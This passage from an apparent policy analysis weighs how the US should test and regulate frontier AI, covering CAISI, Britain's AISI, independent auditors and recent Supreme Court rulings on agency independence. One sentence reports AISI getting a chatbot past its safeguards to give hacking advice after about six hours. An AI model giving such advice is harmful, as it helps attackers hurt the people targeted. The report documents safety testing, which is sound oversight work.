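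Transformer also reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the June export order, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. The halt to the centre's publications began the same month, although its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain appeared in July. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press notes that some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening unless the findings are published.

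### What Britain's institute does better

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can recruit skilled testers. It has about 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which implies that CAISI has around 30. Mint's *AI oversight* gives AISI's annual budget as about £66 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised another £120 million in October. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that Britain spends.

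AISI recruits staff without matching the industry's pay. Apart from senior leaders, its employees earn up to £145,000, about the same as the top federal salary in Washington, and many gave up pay packages worth millions. Some wanted to do interesting work for the public, which is easier at a stable institution with a good reputation. CAISI's changes of leadership may therefore deter more applicants than its pay scale does.

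AISI's results are also good. It found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested, and it got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice after about six hours. Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison is imperfect because some of CAISI's work is classified and the companies decide what to list.

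AISI has no power to license a model, delay its release or order a repair. It doesn't receive information about how companies train their models, and it needs their permission for early access to the models. Companies may give that permission more readily because AISI can't punish them.

The United States could set up a testing team like AISI's, put enforcement in a separate office, and legally require companies to give the testers access. American officials have more leverage than British ones because most of the leading developers are American. But testers who can demand access would probably get less voluntary help than AISI does, and they would need enough skill to notice what a company leaves out.

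### Who pays the evaluators

Private evaluators can offer higher salaries than the government and don't depend on Congress for annual funding. The June draft would require them to have no ties to the companies they check, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. But evaluators whom developers choose and pay still have a financial tie to those developers, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

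The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

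An AI regulator could charge developers a fee, assign the evaluators itself and repeat a sample of their tests. The Associated Press quotes Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn, who asks what government testers are for if companies hire their own. Repeating a sample of the private evaluators' tests would be a good use of a small public staff, and it would show whether those evaluators deserve their licences.

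Tests are harder to repeat for AI than for smoke from a chimney, because two competent teams may get different results from the same model. Random assignment also makes it harder for an evaluator to spend years learning one company's systems. A compromise would be to assign each evaluator to a company for two or three years and then rotate. Private evaluators can reduce the number of skilled officials the government needs, but it would still need enough of them to recognise a bad evaluation.

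### How independent a commission can be

The usual American protection against political misuse was a commission whose members the president could dismiss only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court removed most of that protection on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, leaving two Republicans. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) notes that the dismissal letters accused them only of being inconsistent with the administration's priorities, not of neglecting their duties. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections against dismissal. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss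 the people who use it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court said regulators exercise executive power when they write rules for private parties, decide cases against them or sue them in federal court. An AI commission that set safety rules or suspended models would do at least one of these things, so the president could almost certainly fire its members for any reason. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from being fired without cause because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

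The Court left room for Congress to protect members of an agency from removal if the agency uses no executive power. A board that only tested models and published its findings might qualify, though no court has decided this. If it does, Congress could give testers secure jobs and regulators legal power, but it could not give the same officials both. It could link the two groups, for example by requiring the Commerce Secretary to respond publicly to the board's findings within ten days. The Secretary could still choose not to act on a dangerous model, but would have to explain why.

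The Congressional Research Service also suggests procedural options for Congress, such as Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or requiring more than a bare majority. Suppose a commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. The president's party could not punish a disliked company without an opposition member's vote. But if the president fired the two opposition members, the commission could no longer act against anyone. These rules are better at preventing abuse than at making a reluctant government regulate. They would also be dangerous in an emergency unless one official could issue a temporary order alone.

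The president can already control an office inside Commerce through the Secretary. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom a department head appoints, such as the under secretary in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. This may matter little, since the president can tell the Secretary to dismiss the official and fire a Secretary who refuses. So a commission and a Commerce office now differ much less in independence than they would have a year ago.

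### How judges will read the law

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also affects what either kind of agency can do with its powers. It ended a 40-year-old rule under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they can still consider the agency's expertise. They normally defer to the agency on facts, such as whether a model can write working attack code.

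Undefined terms in a bill are now a bigger risk for an agency. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a loss of control but doesn't define the term. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted any sensible definition from the agency. Now a developer only has to persuade the judge that a narrower definition is the better reading, and the agency may not know which incidents developers must report until the case ends.

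Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by telling the agency to define a term. A court then checks whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave good reasons. H.R. 9363 requires the centre's director to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, based on their characteristics and capabilities, and allows updates. A regulator would need similar clauses for terms such as "frontier model" and "adequate safeguards", because Congress can't list capabilities that no model has yet.

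*Loper Bright* also makes it riskier to regulate AI with old laws. For instance, a judge could now decide, without deferring to the Commerce Department, whether export law covers a foreigner's use of an American model over the internet. That is a good argument for a new statute with clear definitions, but not for a new agency, since Congress could write the same definitions for CAISI.

### A new body or a larger old one

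Enlarging CAISI would probably be quicker than creating a new agency. CAISI already has testers, secure arrangements with developers and colleagues in other agencies, while a new body would need a head, offices, security clearances and hiring rules before it could do much. But an established department can also be slow, as the chemical programme showed, and a new agency is not always slow. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. It did so partly by taking staff from existing regulators. A new AI agency could take over CAISI's staff, although some might leave during the move.

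A new agency would be more focused than the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Commerce's leaders may hesitate to stop a successful American product, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from Commerce to another department for this reason. But officials at a separate agency would be blamed for an AI disaster and get no credit for AI's benefits, so they would have good reason to be too cautious. Congress could reduce that bias by requiring the agency to publish the harm caused by its delays along with the risks it prevented.

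CAISI can draw on relevant experts more easily than a separate agency could. It is part of NIST, which has specialists in measurement and computer security and is about to start testing DNA suppliers. Another part of the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, administers export controls. A separate agency could borrow these people, but it would have to negotiate for their time. Both CAISI and a separate agency would still need weapons scientists, who mostly work for the Energy Department and the military.

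The arguments for and against a separate agency are most evenly balanced on political pressure. A separate agency has its own budget, and its head can speak to Congress without going through a Commerce Secretary, so interference would be easier to see. But visibility also makes an agency a target, and no structure can make an agency regulate if the president appoints someone who doesn't want it to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress, and in February 2025 its acting head, a Trump appointee, still ordered the staff to stop nearly all work.

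Some protections would help whether the testers work in a new agency or an existing one. Congress could require them to publish their findings, with secret details removed, and forbid officials from changing those findings. It could also make the agency explain in writing why it treated two similar models differently. H.R. 9363 has neither rule. It lets the director decide whether to publish, requires a company's consent before the centre publishes information the company supplied, and forbids any government from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. Those promises to companies make sense for a voluntary testing centre that needs their trust, but Congress would have to rewrite them before the centre could enforce anything.

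Congress could give CAISI more money, better pay and binding powers now, and write the law so that its staff and powers could move together to a separate agency later. H.R. 9363 allows, but doesn't require, the Commerce Secretary to study moving CAISI out of NIST or making it an agency within the department.
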